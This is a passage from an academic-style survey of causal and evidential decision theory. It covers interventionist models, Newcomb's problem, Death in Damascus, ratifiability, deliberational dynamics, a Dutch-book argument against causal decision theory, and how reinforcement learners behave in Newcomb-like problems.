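Causal modellers assume the causal Markov condition, according to which a variable is probabilistically independent of everything that is not downstream of it, given the values of its parents. The intervention variable I has no parents, and the prediction is not downstream of it, so the two are independent. The intervention is therefore not evidence about the box, even though the choice is. If the agent's credence in the million is q, it is still q given that she intervenes to take one box. The ordinary conditional formula then gives 1,000,000q for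 one box and 1,000,000q + 1,000 for both, the same figures as CDT.

Pearl writes the intervention into the rule itself:

U(x) = sum over outcomes y of P(y | do(x)) × utility(y)

He thinks common sense requires an agent to see every real decision as an intervention. He avoided the name "causal decision theory" so as not to hint that any other kind of theory could guide a decision.

In Pearl's expression, do(x) stands for the surgery that produces a new model. Vassend (2022) stresses in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that do(x) is not an event in the original model, although the expression looks like a conditional probability. Meek and Glymour instead condition on a variable that belongs to the model. The two methods agree when the agent knows the chances, but can disagree when she doesn't.

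### Crystal balls and time travellers

Christopher Hitchcock extended the proposal to "exotic" choices, in which the agent has learned something about the effects of what she is about to do from a crystal ball or a time traveller. In Stern's *The Chances of Choices*, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause this, and so can a genetic condition that is far more dangerous to the baby than smoking. She would slightly dislike smoking.

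I → smoking → low weight ← genetic condition

Suppose the condition has a probability of 0.1 and always makes a baby underweight, smoking does so half the time, and nothing else does. Given the oracle's news, the probability of the condition is 1 if she doesn't smoke and 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), about 0.18, if she does. Two independent causes become correlated once someone learns of their common effect, and here one of the causes is her own intervention. So Meek and Glymour's rule favours taking up smoking because that makes the condition less probable, even though she cannot change the genes.

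As with counterfactuals, the order of operations matters. If she first updates on the news and then performs the surgery, her credence in the condition is the same for both options and she has no reason to smoke. Stern proposes another repair, in which she updates on an imagined outside cause of the low weight instead of on the news itself. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that foreknowledge creates no new problem for CDT, and that some of the supposed problems are problems for theories of counterfactual supposition.

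### An agent unsure of the causes

Hitchcock considered only agents who put all their credence in one causal model. Few people are in that position. Lewis's theory covers uncertainty, but his dependency hypotheses are so detailed that, as Joyce pointed out, nobody could entertain one. Stern replaces them with causal hypotheses, each a graph over the variables that the agent has in mind together with a set of chances that fits the graph. Her list of variables must include any common cause of two others, but may leave out the rest of the universe. The published version of this proposal is *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), and the formula is

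U(a) = sum over K of P(K) × V(do(a) and K)

The smoker may be unable to tell whether a lesion causes smoking or smoking causes the lesion. With the earlier utilities of +10 for smoking and −100 for cancer, the first graph gives expected utilities of −4 for smoking and −14 for abstaining. On the second graph, where intervening and conditioning coincide, they are −17.5 and −7.6. If her credence in the first graph is k, smoking has the higher expected utility when 10k > 9.9(1 − k), or when k is above about one half.

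This way of averaging over graphs has a foundation like that of ordinary expected utility. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences among acts meet certain conditions of consistency, she ranks acts as if she had credences over states and utilities for outcomes, and maximised expected utility. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, prove a counterpart for an agent who doesn't know which causal model governs her surroundings. If her preferences among interventions are consistent in Savage's sense, she acts as if she had credences over the possible models and maximised

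sum over models g of P(g) × [sum over outcomes y of P in g of (y | do(a)) × utility(y)]

The theorem takes interventions as its options, so it offers no support for the claim that choices are interventions.

The weights P(K) in Stern's formula do not vary with the act. This matters because the Markov condition constrains chances, and credences that average over several possible chances need not obey it. Suppose you trust two weather forecasters equally. Both treat rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai as independent, but one puts the chance of each at 0.8 and the other at 0.4. Your credence in bad air is therefore 0.6. If you then see rain in New Orleans, you should trust the first forecaster more, and your credence in bad air should rise to about 0.67, although you are still sure that the two events are causally unrelated.

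The same thing can happen with a choice. Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* builds on Stern's point with the case of an agent who is sure that smoking doesn't cause cancer. She divides her credence equally between two hypotheses. On one, the chance that she will intervene to smoke and the chance of cancer are both 0.9, and on the other both are 0.1. Conditional on her intervening to smoke, her credence in the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and her credence in cancer rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she conditions on her intervention, as Meek and Glymour advise, she will avoid smoking because of a correlation she knows to be spurious. Keeping the weights on the hypotheses fixed prevents this, but the resulting formula is no longer conditional expected utility, so the two camps can no longer be said to share one rule.

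Stern later looked for a way to save it. If every hypothesis gives the intervention the same chance, intervening is not evidence for any of them, and the spurious correlation disappears. An agent meets this condition if she knows the chances of her own choices, or if she accepts a stronger principle, that a choice is genuine only if all her options are equally likely beforehand. The stronger principle also resolves the oracle case, because if news made one option likelier, she would no longer have a genuine choice. But the principle is hard to believe, since people's character and upbringing incline them one way in most choices. Stern allows that it may be false, and thinks that if it is, this would be the start of an argument against CDT's recommendations.

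### Room for an intervention

Everything so far assumes that the agent can regard her act as cut off from its usual causes. That assumption holds only if her deliberation supplies a cause of the act that is independent of the other causes in the graph.

Schwarz objects that there may be no such cause. Suppose the agent's disposition fully determines her choice, and the predictor sometimes errs only because he has imperfect evidence of that disposition. The graph then contains a random term for the prediction but none for the choice, so nothing could intervene on the choice. The agent would need a strong kind of free will to be an exception, and few people think robots have it. "But robots still face decisions", and many people study decision theory to build them.

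Adding a random term to the choice doesn't necessarily help. In Schwarz's next example, electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box regardless of her disposition. The fluctuations are independent of the prediction, so they qualify as interventions in the technical sense, but she doesn't control them and they don't respond to what she wants. Evaluating one-boxing by conditioning on such a twitch would therefore evaluate something that happens to her rather than something she chooses.

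Stern reaches a similar conclusion by varying the predictor. If the predictor cannot be wrong, no outside cause can make the choice differ from the prediction, and the agent should regard herself as unable to intervene. She should also regard herself as unable to intervene if the predictor is right 95% of the time and his errors are pure chance, with no cause. The same is true if he errs only when the air pressure fluctuates, because she doesn't control the air pressure. In all these cases, Stern thinks EDT gives the right advice, which is to take one box.

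A defender of Pearl can reply that an agent in these situations has no decision to make. Stern answers that the agent still doesn't know what she will do and can deliberate about it. Even if it is already true that someone will go for a walk in five minutes, she can still decide whether to. The defender's reply is also awkward for Newcomb's problem, where an agent who has no reason to think herself an exception to the predictor's record should be confident that she isn't intervening. She would then be following advice meant for a situation she believes she is not in. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn instead models how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her action. He argues that when the model includes those causes, one-boxing is rational within causal decision theory.

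Schwarz at first thought that a causal theorist could do without interventions. Stern's formula has two safeguards against spurious correlations: it fixes the weights on the hypotheses, and it uses do() inside each of them. Schwarz argued that the first is enough. Newcomb's problem could have two causal hypotheses with the same graph, one on which the prediction is certain to be "one box" and another on which it is certain to be "both". Within each hypothesis the contents of the box are settled, so conditioning on the ordinary act does not change their probability, and taking both boxes wins by $1,000. Robots and twitching muscles then pose no difficulty. But as Schwarz said, the resulting theory is essentially that of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal models as the hypotheses.

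After a conversation with Stern, Schwarz partly withdrew the suggestion. His *IDT again* explains that a standard causal model cannot contain an idle arrow, one that could be deleted without any conflict between the graph and the probabilities. If the box is certain to be empty whatever the predictor foresaw, the arrow from prediction to box is idle. Ordinary causal models therefore seem to require a single hypothesis for Newcomb's problem, with a 0.99 chance that the prediction matches the choice. The agent expects the predictor to have foreseen her decision, so she can hardly see it as an outside cause, and even Stern's theory seems to recommend taking one box. Lewis and Skyrms can still recommend taking both because they stipulate that the contents are fixed, which the causal graph does not do.

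### Bets on one's own past

If determinism is true, no choice has an outside cause. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Arif Ahmed uses determinism to construct a pair of bets with the same payoffs as Hedden's bets A and B. An agent who is sure of determinism knows that she will win $1 if she takes A and lose $1 if she takes B, but B pays $9 more than A whether or not the past determines that she takes A. If p is her credence that the past determines that she takes A, the surgical calculation gives expected payoffs, in dollars, of 11p − 10 for A and 11p − 1 for B. CDT therefore recommends B, the bet she is certain to lose, and Ahmed concludes that this refutes CDT.

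In a causal graph, the past determines the bet with no random term, and do(B) cuts the only arrow into the bet. The calculation then gives weight to a case in which the past determines that she takes A and she takes B anyway. The argument for B depends entirely on this case, which pays $10 but which she knows cannot happen.

One reply is that the past would have been slightly different had she bet differently. CDT then permits the winning bet, as Gallow argued in reply to Hedden. But causal decision theorists usually hold the past fixed to defend taking both boxes, and Adam Elga turned this tension into a dilemma for them under determinism. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, responds by treating the laws of nature as a kind of predictor and using the fact that CDT's recommendations can vary with how likely the agent thinks she is to perform each act.

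In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment grants that Ahmed's examples support EDT and that Newcomb cases support CDT, and concludes that neither theory is adequate. He proposes that an agent consider how probable a good outcome is in the possible worlds where she performs the act and everything her decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is. Stern's treatment of the perfect predictor suggests a simpler answer, that an agent who is certain of determinism is certain that she cannot intervene, so she should condition on the bet and take A. This handles Ahmed's case well, but it would also make such an agent take one box in Newcomb's problem if her disposition is the sole cause of her choice, which few causal decision theorists would accept.

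### Being partly confident that one is intervening

Most people are certain neither that they can intervene nor that they can't. Let c be an agent's credence that her decision is an intervention. An obvious suggestion is to average the two expected utilities:

c × U(act) + (1 − c) × V(act)

For Newcomb's problem with the 99% predictor, this gives

one box: c × 1,000,000q + (1 − c) × 990,000

both boxes: c × (1,000,000q + 1,000) + (1 − c) × 11,000

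The terms in q are the same in both lines and cancel. Taking both boxes is better only if 1,000c > 979,000(1 − c), or c is above 979/980, about 0.99898. If the predictor is right with probability p, the threshold is 1 − 0.001/(2p − 1), so even with a 60% predictor, c must be above 0.995. The threshold is so high because taking both boxes gains the agent only $1,000 if she is intervening, but lowers her expected payoff by hundreds of thousands of dollars if she is not.

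Few agents could reasonably reach such a threshold. Suppose, as Stern does in one example, that the predictor is right by luck about half of the people who intervene. If it is right 99% of the time overall, then at most 2% of the people it faces can be intervening. An agent with no special information about herself should therefore have a c of at most 0.02.

This average is the very extension of Meek and Glymour's view that Stern considers the most natural one, and he rejects it in Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*. His reason has nothing to do with the threshold. The average treats every failure to intervene alike, although an act can have several causes and the agent may know that some of them play no part in her decision. Moriah wants to colour her skin yellow for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes yellowish skin and fatigue, and an obsession with Halloween causes yellowish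 skin and ostracism at school:

fatigue ← iron deficiency → yellow skin ← obsession → ostracism

Moriah knows that iron deficiency isn't making her want the costume, but she suspects an obsession might be. Her choice could therefore be evidence that she will be ostracised, but it isn't evidence that she will be tired. The average still counts fatigue against the costume, because V uses the probability of fatigue given yellow skin from any cause.

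Stern's alternative adds the agent's intention to the graph as a variable of its own and leaves open what causes it:

U(x) = sum over K of P(K) × V(intention to do x, and K)

On some hypotheses Moriah's intention has no causes in the graph and is an intervention, while on others her obsession causes it. She gives no credence to iron deficiency causing it, so fatigue drops out of the sum. In Newcomb's problem, the only relevant way to fail to intervene is for the agent's disposition to cause her intention. If her intention also reliably leads to the act, the new formula reduces to the simple average, and the threshold remains 0.99898.

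The formula implies that the correlation between smoking and cancer should carry some weight in a smoker's decision even if a lesion explains all of it, because she can't be sure that her genes play no part in her intention to smoke. With the utilities used earlier, and when her intention is as closely tied to the lesion as smoking is, she should smoke only if c is above about one half. Most philosophers will dislike this consequence, but Stern accepts it. He thinks that the usual verdict in favour of smoking relies on an unexamined assumption that the smoker is intervening.

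### Choosing not to interfere

Vassend's argument for CDT concerns an option that is not an intervention. Suppose your computer works well most of the time, you know nothing about repairs, and there is no repair shop nearby. You should leave it alone, because doing so won't change how well it works and any attempt to repair it will probably make it worse.

Vassend models this with a system in which U influences X, and the result is good when the two match. Suppose U takes each of two values half the time and X matches it 90% of the time, so the probability of a good result is 0.9. Forcing X to either value breaks its link with U and lowers that probability to 0.5. The causal theorist can therefore state exactly why doing nothing is better than either intervention. Doing nothing leaves the graph and its probabilities unchanged, while each intervention replaces them with something worse.

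According to Vassend, the evidential theorist cannot consistently accept both reasons. The conflict is easiest to see if the agent has credences about what she will do. Her overall credence in a good result is then an average of her credences given each option. If her credence given doing nothing equals that average, the other options cannot all be worse than average. Vassend's more general claim does not assume that the agent assigns probabilities to her acts.

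EDT can still recommend the right act here, which is to leave the computer alone, given credences of 0.9 if you leave it alone and 0.5 if you meddle. Vassend objects that EDT cannot reproduce the reasoning behind this choice, which matters because people who face such a choice often have no precise probabilities, only the two reasons. An evidentialist might answer that she can restate the two reasons by comparing each option with doing nothing, instead of with her overall credence. Vassend anticipates the broader reply that EDT need not explain where its probabilities come from, and answers that EDT and CDT would be indistinguishable if both sides could justify their probabilities in any way they liked.

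## Choosing when the choice changes one's beliefs

In Newcomb's problem, it makes no difference to CDT if the agent's credence in the million changes while she deliberates, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 at every credence. But her credence probably should change. If she starts to lean towards one box, and she knows that choices and predictions tend to match, she should become more confident that the million is there. For any state K, the laws of probability require that

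P(K) = sum over acts of P(K | act) × P(act)

If an agent has credences about what she will do, they help determine her credences about states of the world, so CDT's recommendation can change as she makes up her mind.

### Predicting one's own choice

Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that nobody can regard an act as open to her and also estimate how likely she is to perform it. This is easiest to see when the agent is certain what she will do. Levi (2007) explains in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that someone who is absolutely certain of a proposition has ruled out its negation as a serious possibility, so a woman who is certain that she will stay at home has nothing left to decide. Levi also rejected weaker credences about one's own acts, and concluded that Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory and evidential decision theory all rely on probabilities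 that no deliberating agent has.

Levi's claim that people can't have credences about the acts they are choosing between is more plausible if credences are just dispositions to bet. The traditional way to measure someone's credence in an event is to find the odds at which she would take either side of a bet on it. But if you offer her a bet that pays $100 if she stays at home, she will probably stay at home, so the bet changes the credence it was supposed to measure. Joyce replied in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002) that Levi's arguments rely on a flawed account of how to measure belief. A bet can change a credence that she already had, just as a thermometer can warm the liquid it is dipped in. Joyce also pointed out that CDT doesn't need credences about acts. EDT does seem to need them, because it uses P(state | act), which is a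 ratio with P(act) as its denominator.

Joyce thinks that beliefs about one's present options are unusual. Under his principle of evidential autonomy, an agent who regards herself as free may hold beliefs about her own acts that don't match her prior evidence about what she will do. Suppose a man has turned down every invitation for ten years. His friends should expect him to turn down the next one, but he need not expect this himself, because if he decides to accept, his decision will be better evidence than his record. Joyce (2007) uses this idea in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* against Richard Jeffrey, who had come to doubt that an agent facing Newcomb's problem can see herself as choosing freely. Joyce thinks that the agent's beliefs about her act are so closely tied to its causes that she can create evidence strong enough to outweigh any earlier correlation.

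In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern finds a similar thought in Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that "to us now what we do affects only the probability of the future". Stern uses it to justify his treatment of oracles, arguing that a choice is genuine only if the agent can treat it as irrelevant to whatever she already has evidence about.

Even if Joyce is right that people can have these credences, they may not be able to settle on one. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a machine that predicts what people will do and shows its prediction to Bob, who tries to do the opposite. Either the prediction is wrong or Bob fails to do the opposite. The same puzzle arises if Bob is very good at predicting himself and is inclined to do the opposite of what he predicts. Bob acts this way only because he is contrary, but other people can have good reasons to do the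 same.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper took their example from an old story. A man in Damascus knows he has an appointment with Death at midnight. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he will survive if Death is waiting in the other city. Death is a good predictor and has already chosen the city where he expects the man to be.

Suppose Death is right 90% of the time about people who go to either city. Let survival have a utility of 1 and dying a utility of 0, and let p be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. Then

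P(Death in Aleppo) = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

U(Aleppo) = 0.9 − 0.8p

U(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8p

If he is fairly sure he will stay (p = 0.1), Aleppo has an expected utility of 0.82 and Damascus 0.18, so he should leave. But once he is fairly sure he will leave (p = 0.9), the figures are reversed and he should stay. The two cities are equally good only at p = 1/2.

EDT gives both cities a value of 0.1 and is indifferent between them. This is a realistic estimate of his prospects, since only one in ten of the people Death predicts will survive. At p = 1/2, CDT gives each city an expected utility of 0.5, which is much more optimistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levinstein and Soares proposed functional decision theory partly to deal with unstable cases like this one.

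### The psychopath button

The man in Damascus has no obviously correct choice, so critics can't easily accuse CDT of making the wrong one. In 2007 Andy Egan published examples in which he thought CDT makes the wrong choice. In the best known, a man can press a button that will kill every psychopath. He would prefer a world without psychopaths, but not if he has to die for it, and he is nearly certain that only a psychopath would press the button.

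Let pressing be worth +10 if he is not a psychopath and −90 if he is, and let not pressing be worth 0. His probability of being a psychopath is 0.95 given that he presses and 0.05 given that he doesn't. If p is now his credence that he will press,

P(psychopath) = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p

U(press) = 10 − 100 × P(psychopath) = 5 − 90p

A man who is sure that he won't press has a credence of 0.05 that he is a psychopath, so pressing has an expected utility of 5 and looks better than not pressing. If he becomes sure that he will press, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.95 and the expected utility of pressing falls to −85. The two options are equally good when his credence p that he will press is 1/18, or about 0.056, which makes his credence that he is a psychopath 0.1.

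Egan took CDT to hold fixed the agent's initial views about what his acts would cause. On this reading of CDT, a man who starts out confident that he is not a psychopath should press the button. Egan thought pressing was plainly irrational, and many philosophers have agreed. Under EDT, he should not press, because V is −85 for pressing and 0 for not pressing.

### Ratifiable acts

Jeffrey had already proposed a relevant test, which asks whether an act is ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best supposing one has finally decided to perform it. He introduced the test to make EDT recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the agent has decided to take one box, the million is very probably there, and she would get $1,000 more by taking both. If she has decided to take both, the million is probably not there, but taking both is still better by $1,000. So only taking both boxes is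 ratifiable. Jeffrey later conceded that the test does not make EDT agree with CDT in every case, and Joyce argued that the reason for caring about ratifiability is itself causal.

Causal decision theorists have their own version. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes U(B || A) for the causal expected utility that the agent expects to assign to B once she has irrevocably decided on A. An act A is then ratifiable when

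U(A || A) ≥ U(B || A) for every alternative B

Neither city passes this test, and pressing the button and not pressing it both fail too. Supposing the man has decided to press, pressing has an expected utility of −85 and not pressing is better. Supposing he has decided not to press, pressing has an expected utility of 5 and is better. He therefore cannot use the rule "choose a ratifiable act" to decide.

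Tossing a coin helps in Death in Damascus if Death can foresee that the man will toss a coin but not how it will land. Once the man has decided to toss, Death is equally likely to be in either city, so choosing either city outright is no better than tossing. But randomising doesn't help in every one of Egan's cases, as Joyce shows with one about an assassin. You have a gun aimed at a bad king. Shooting and hitting him is worth +10. If you shoot and miss, he will have you tortured, which is worth −10. Refraining is worth 0. In your population, 30% of people have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they always miss, but it also tends to give them the nerve to shoot. Of the people with the lesion, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of the people without it.

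At the start, shooting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4. But 75% of the people who shoot have the lesion, so if you suppose you have decided to shoot, the expected utility of shooting is −5. Only 12.5% of those who refrain have the lesion, so if you suppose you have decided to refrain, it is 7.5. If you decide to let a coin choose, and tossing a coin is no evidence about the lesion, your credence in the lesion stays at 0.3. Shooting then still has an expected utility of 4, which is better than any gamble between shooting (4) and refraining (0), so no mixture of the two acts is ratifiable.

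If no option is ratifiable, perhaps the agent should choose the one that comes closest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Gallow and David Barnett with this idea. For two options, the degree of ratifiability of A is U(A given A) − U(B given A). Pressing the button scores −85 and not pressing scores −5, so the man should not press it, as Egan wanted. But in the assassin's case, with Joyce's numbers, shooting scores −5 and refraining scores −7.5, so the proposal recommends shooting, whereas Egan thinks the assassin should refrain. Jack Spencer also objects that in some cases the proposal forbids an option that the agent will take, even though taking it is evidence that it has better prospects than all the others.

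### Deliberation as a process

Brian Skyrms treated deliberation as a process in which the agent keeps revising her credences about her own acts. In the version that Joyce describes, she starts with some credence in each act and calculates each act's causal expected utility. She then works out the value of her present state of indecision, which is the average of those utilities weighted by how likely she thinks each act is. Acts that beat the average become more probable and acts that fall short become less probable. One rule for doing this, which needs positive utilities, is

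new P(act) = old P(act) × U(act) / average U

Her new credences about her acts alter her credences about the states, so she recalculates the utilities and repeats the process. It stops when every act that still has some probability is equally good. For a man in Damascus whose initial credence in going to Aleppo is 0.2, the rule gives

| Round | P(Aleppo) | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|---|
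| Start | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Joyce uses this model to answer Egan. On his view, CDT tells an agent how to evaluate her acts given her current credences, but she should act on that evaluation only once she has taken in all the available evidence about what her acts would cause and is confident that she will do what the evaluation favours. The assassin's initial evaluation meets neither condition, since her own inclination to shoot is part of the evidence and she hasn't yet taken it into account, and she isn't confident that she will shoot. On Joyce's preferred way of updating, shooting looks better only while she thinks she probably won't shoot, with a credence below 0.4 that she will.

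At the balance point, she judges shooting and refraining equally good, and Joyce says she may pick either. He softens this by interpreting her final credences as the strengths of her motives. Her credence is 0.4 in shooting and 0.6 in refraining, so she leans towards refraining, but not strongly enough to make shooting irrational.

These figures depend on what else she revises when her credence in shooting changes. Joyce holds fixed the proportion of people who shoot among those with the lesion and among those without it, which suits an agent who sees her choice as partly an effect of the lesion. She could instead hold fixed the probability of the lesion given each act, as in the calculations above for Damascus and the button. The balance point is then at a credence of 0.6 in shooting, and she leans towards shooting. Joyce prefers his own method but admits that he has no principled argument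 against the other. It is hard to conclude much from which way the agent leans when the choice of method can reverse it.

Frank Arntzenius agrees with Joyce that deliberation in such cases can end in probabilities over the options instead of a single option, but they disagree about regret. As soon as the assassin is convinced that she will perform either act, she will wish she had picked the other. Arntzenius counts this against the act, and relates it to the principle that an agent's present desires should match the desires she expects to have after getting more evidence. Joyce replies, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2012), that an agent can rationally choose what she knows she will regret. Otherwise, the man in Damascus would have no rational choice between the two cities.

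Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both responses because they think deliberation should settle on an option. A critic who shares Egan's intuition has the more specific complaint that Joyce's view permits the man to press the psychopath button at the balance point, where he is 17 times as confident that he won't press as that he will. If he does press, he will immediately have a credence of 0.95 that he has killed himself. Joyce can say that the man didn't have this evidence when he chose, but the man knew he would have it if he pressed.

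### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

When one-boxers tell two-boxers that they could have been rich, two-boxers reply that they never had the chance. That reply doesn't work if an agent gives away money she could have kept. Oesterheld and Conitzer construct such a case in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no random device that the seller cannot predict.

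If he buys a box, it contains the $3 with probability 0.25, so his expected gain is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. EDT recommends declining, which would lose him nothing.

CDT uses his credence that the money is in a box before he takes his own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 and box 2, and p₀ his credence that she predicted he would buy neither. Then

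P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

The three credences add up to 1, so the two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀. At least one of them is therefore 1/2 or more, and buying that box has a causal expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. So CDT recommends buying a box whatever he believes about the prediction.

The buyer can foresee his loss, since he knows that whichever box he buys will be empty three times out of four. Under CDT he ignores this, because buying the box doesn't empty it. As soon as he has paid, he will agree with the seller that his box is worth only 75 cents. Deliberating for longer doesn't stop him from buying, because even if he ends up leaning equally towards the two boxes, each seems to have at least an even chance of containing $3.

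A causal decision theorist can object that "expected loss" here means a loss calculated with EDT's probabilities, which are in dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer, on Monday, treats Tuesday's choice like any other future event. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a series of trades that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and many of them accept expected utility theory partly because agents who violate it are vulnerable to Dutch books.

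Defenders of CDT can deny that the seller could predict the buyer, but she doesn't need to predict him well. If she is right 60% of the time about which box he will buy, she can put $2.25 in the other box instead of $3. He will still buy, and she will make 10 cents per sale on average. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that, after about 2.2 million rounds, had won 61% more rounds than it had lost. A buyer could protect himself by tossing a coin the seller can't see, but CDT never requires this, because he can do no better by tossing than by buying whichever box looks best. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has, she can run it and predict it perfectly, so a defender would have to say that no such program can follow CDT.

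Defenders of CDT can also deny the premise that a foreseeable loss makes a choice irrational. For the two-step version, they can appeal to a common view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an agent on Monday controls only Monday's choice, so theories should evaluate her choices one at a time, and a sequence is rational if each choice in it is. They can add that CDT already changes its recommendation over time in Newcomb's problem, where an agent would pay to commit herself to taking one box before the prediction but not afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that in Newcomb's problem the agent loses her influence over the box between those two times, whereas no similar change happens between Monday and Tuesday. This reply seems right, and the view about sequences doesn't help with the single offer, which involves only one choice.

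It may be possible to repair CDT instead. Evaluating whole plans in advance would prevent the Monday payment but not the purchase in the single offer. Ratifiability rules out every option, because buying either box makes the other look better and declining makes both look good. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider letting the buyer hold several probability distributions at once and judge each option by the distribution under which it does worst. Each box is probably empty under one of his distributions, so he declines. The same rule still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But the rule drops an assumption shared by every version of CDT discussed so far, that a rational agent has a single credence in each state.

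### What learning agents settle on

Engineers often build agents that learn by trial and error which actions are rewarded. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such agents learn when the rewards depend on both their actions and their policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The motivating example is a self-driving car that is always careful. If a single car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't know which days those are and treat it normally, so careful driving works well. But if a whole fleet is known to be careful, other drivers cut in front of its cars, and the fleet's journeys take longer.

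Bell and colleagues study value-based agents. For each action in each situation, such an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows. It increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate, but still tries the others now and then. Bell and colleagues prove that if the agent's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, it can only converge to a ratifiable policy. If another action brought more reward under the policy it had settled on, the agent would eventually discover this by trying that action, and would then change its policy.

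In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the agent's policy. If x is the probability that the agent takes one box, the average rewards are

one box: 10x

both boxes: 10x + 5

The agent finds that taking both boxes gives 5 more reward than taking one, whatever its policy, so the only policy it can settle on is always to take both, which gives a reward of 5. But a policy that takes one box with probability x has an overall reward of x × 10x + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x, which is highest at x = 1, where the agent always takes one box and receives 10. This result depends on the agent trying both actions indefinitely. An agent that stopped experimenting early could keep taking one box because it would never discover that taking both gives more.

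What an agent learns to do also depends on what the predictor foresees. If the predictor foresees the action itself with a fixed accuracy, an ordinary learner will find that taking one box pays better on average, and will take one box. The same learner can therefore behave like an evidential decision theorist in this version of Newcomb's problem and like a causal decision theorist in the version where the predictor foresees only the probabilities with which the agent chooses. Bell and colleagues consider the second version more realistic for AI systems, which can choose pseudo-randomly, though someone with the source code may be able to work out their probabilities.

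Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. An agent may still fail to reach one. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and this is also the best policy. A common type of learner, which takes the best-looking action except for a small and shrinking share of random trials, never mixes its actions evenly and so never converges. Another type mixes actions according to their estimated values and becomes less random over time. In experiments with a variant where Death's visit is less bad in Aleppo, this type reliably learned the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, provided it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which such an agent almost surely never converges. They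 suspect the same is true of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, when a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds. Their experiments support this, but they have not proved it.

A learner could avoid settling for 5 in Newcomb's problem by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions, although Bell and colleagues say it is unclear how practical this would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their results as a reason to build agents that evaluate policies more directly, and implements one for small Newcomb-like problems. This agent ranks policies by their lowest expected reward across a set of possibilities, much like the cautious buyer who declines both boxes.

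## Choosing a policy instead of a single action

A trial-and-error learner in Newcomb's problem can end up with the smaller reward because it compares actions, while the predictor responds to its policy. To compare policies, an agent needs a causal model in which the policy is a variable. The usual graph of Newcomb's problem has only a vague "disposition" variable.

### The decision rule as a variable

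MacDermott and colleagues replace the disposition with something more definite. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has one extra parent, its mechanism. The value of the mechanism sets the probability distribution of the variable given its other parents. The mechanism of a choice is the agent's decision rule, which gives her action for each observation she might make. The mechanism of a prediction sets how likely the predictor is to make each prediction. Without the mechanism of the payoff, which plays no part here, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

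choice ← rule → mechanism of the prediction → prediction

choice → payoff ← prediction

The operation do(choice = one box) cuts the arrow from the rule to the choice, so it doesn't affect the prediction, and CDT still recommends taking both boxes. The operation do(rule = take one box) cuts none of the arrows shown here, so it changes the prediction as well as the choice. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected payoff is $990,000 for the one-box rule and $11,000 for the two-box rule. EDT gives the same figures for the two acts, but here they measure the effect of an intervention on the rule.

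Two experiments would show the difference. An experimenter could measure the effect of the choice by telling people at random which boxes to take, in a way the predictor could not foresee. She could measure the effect of the rule by assigning people rules at random before the predictor examines them.

The graph assumes that changing the rule would change the prediction, which is not true of every predictor. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention a predictor that reads the agent's DNA at birth. Changing her rule as an adult would not change that prediction, so even an intervention on the rule favours taking both boxes.

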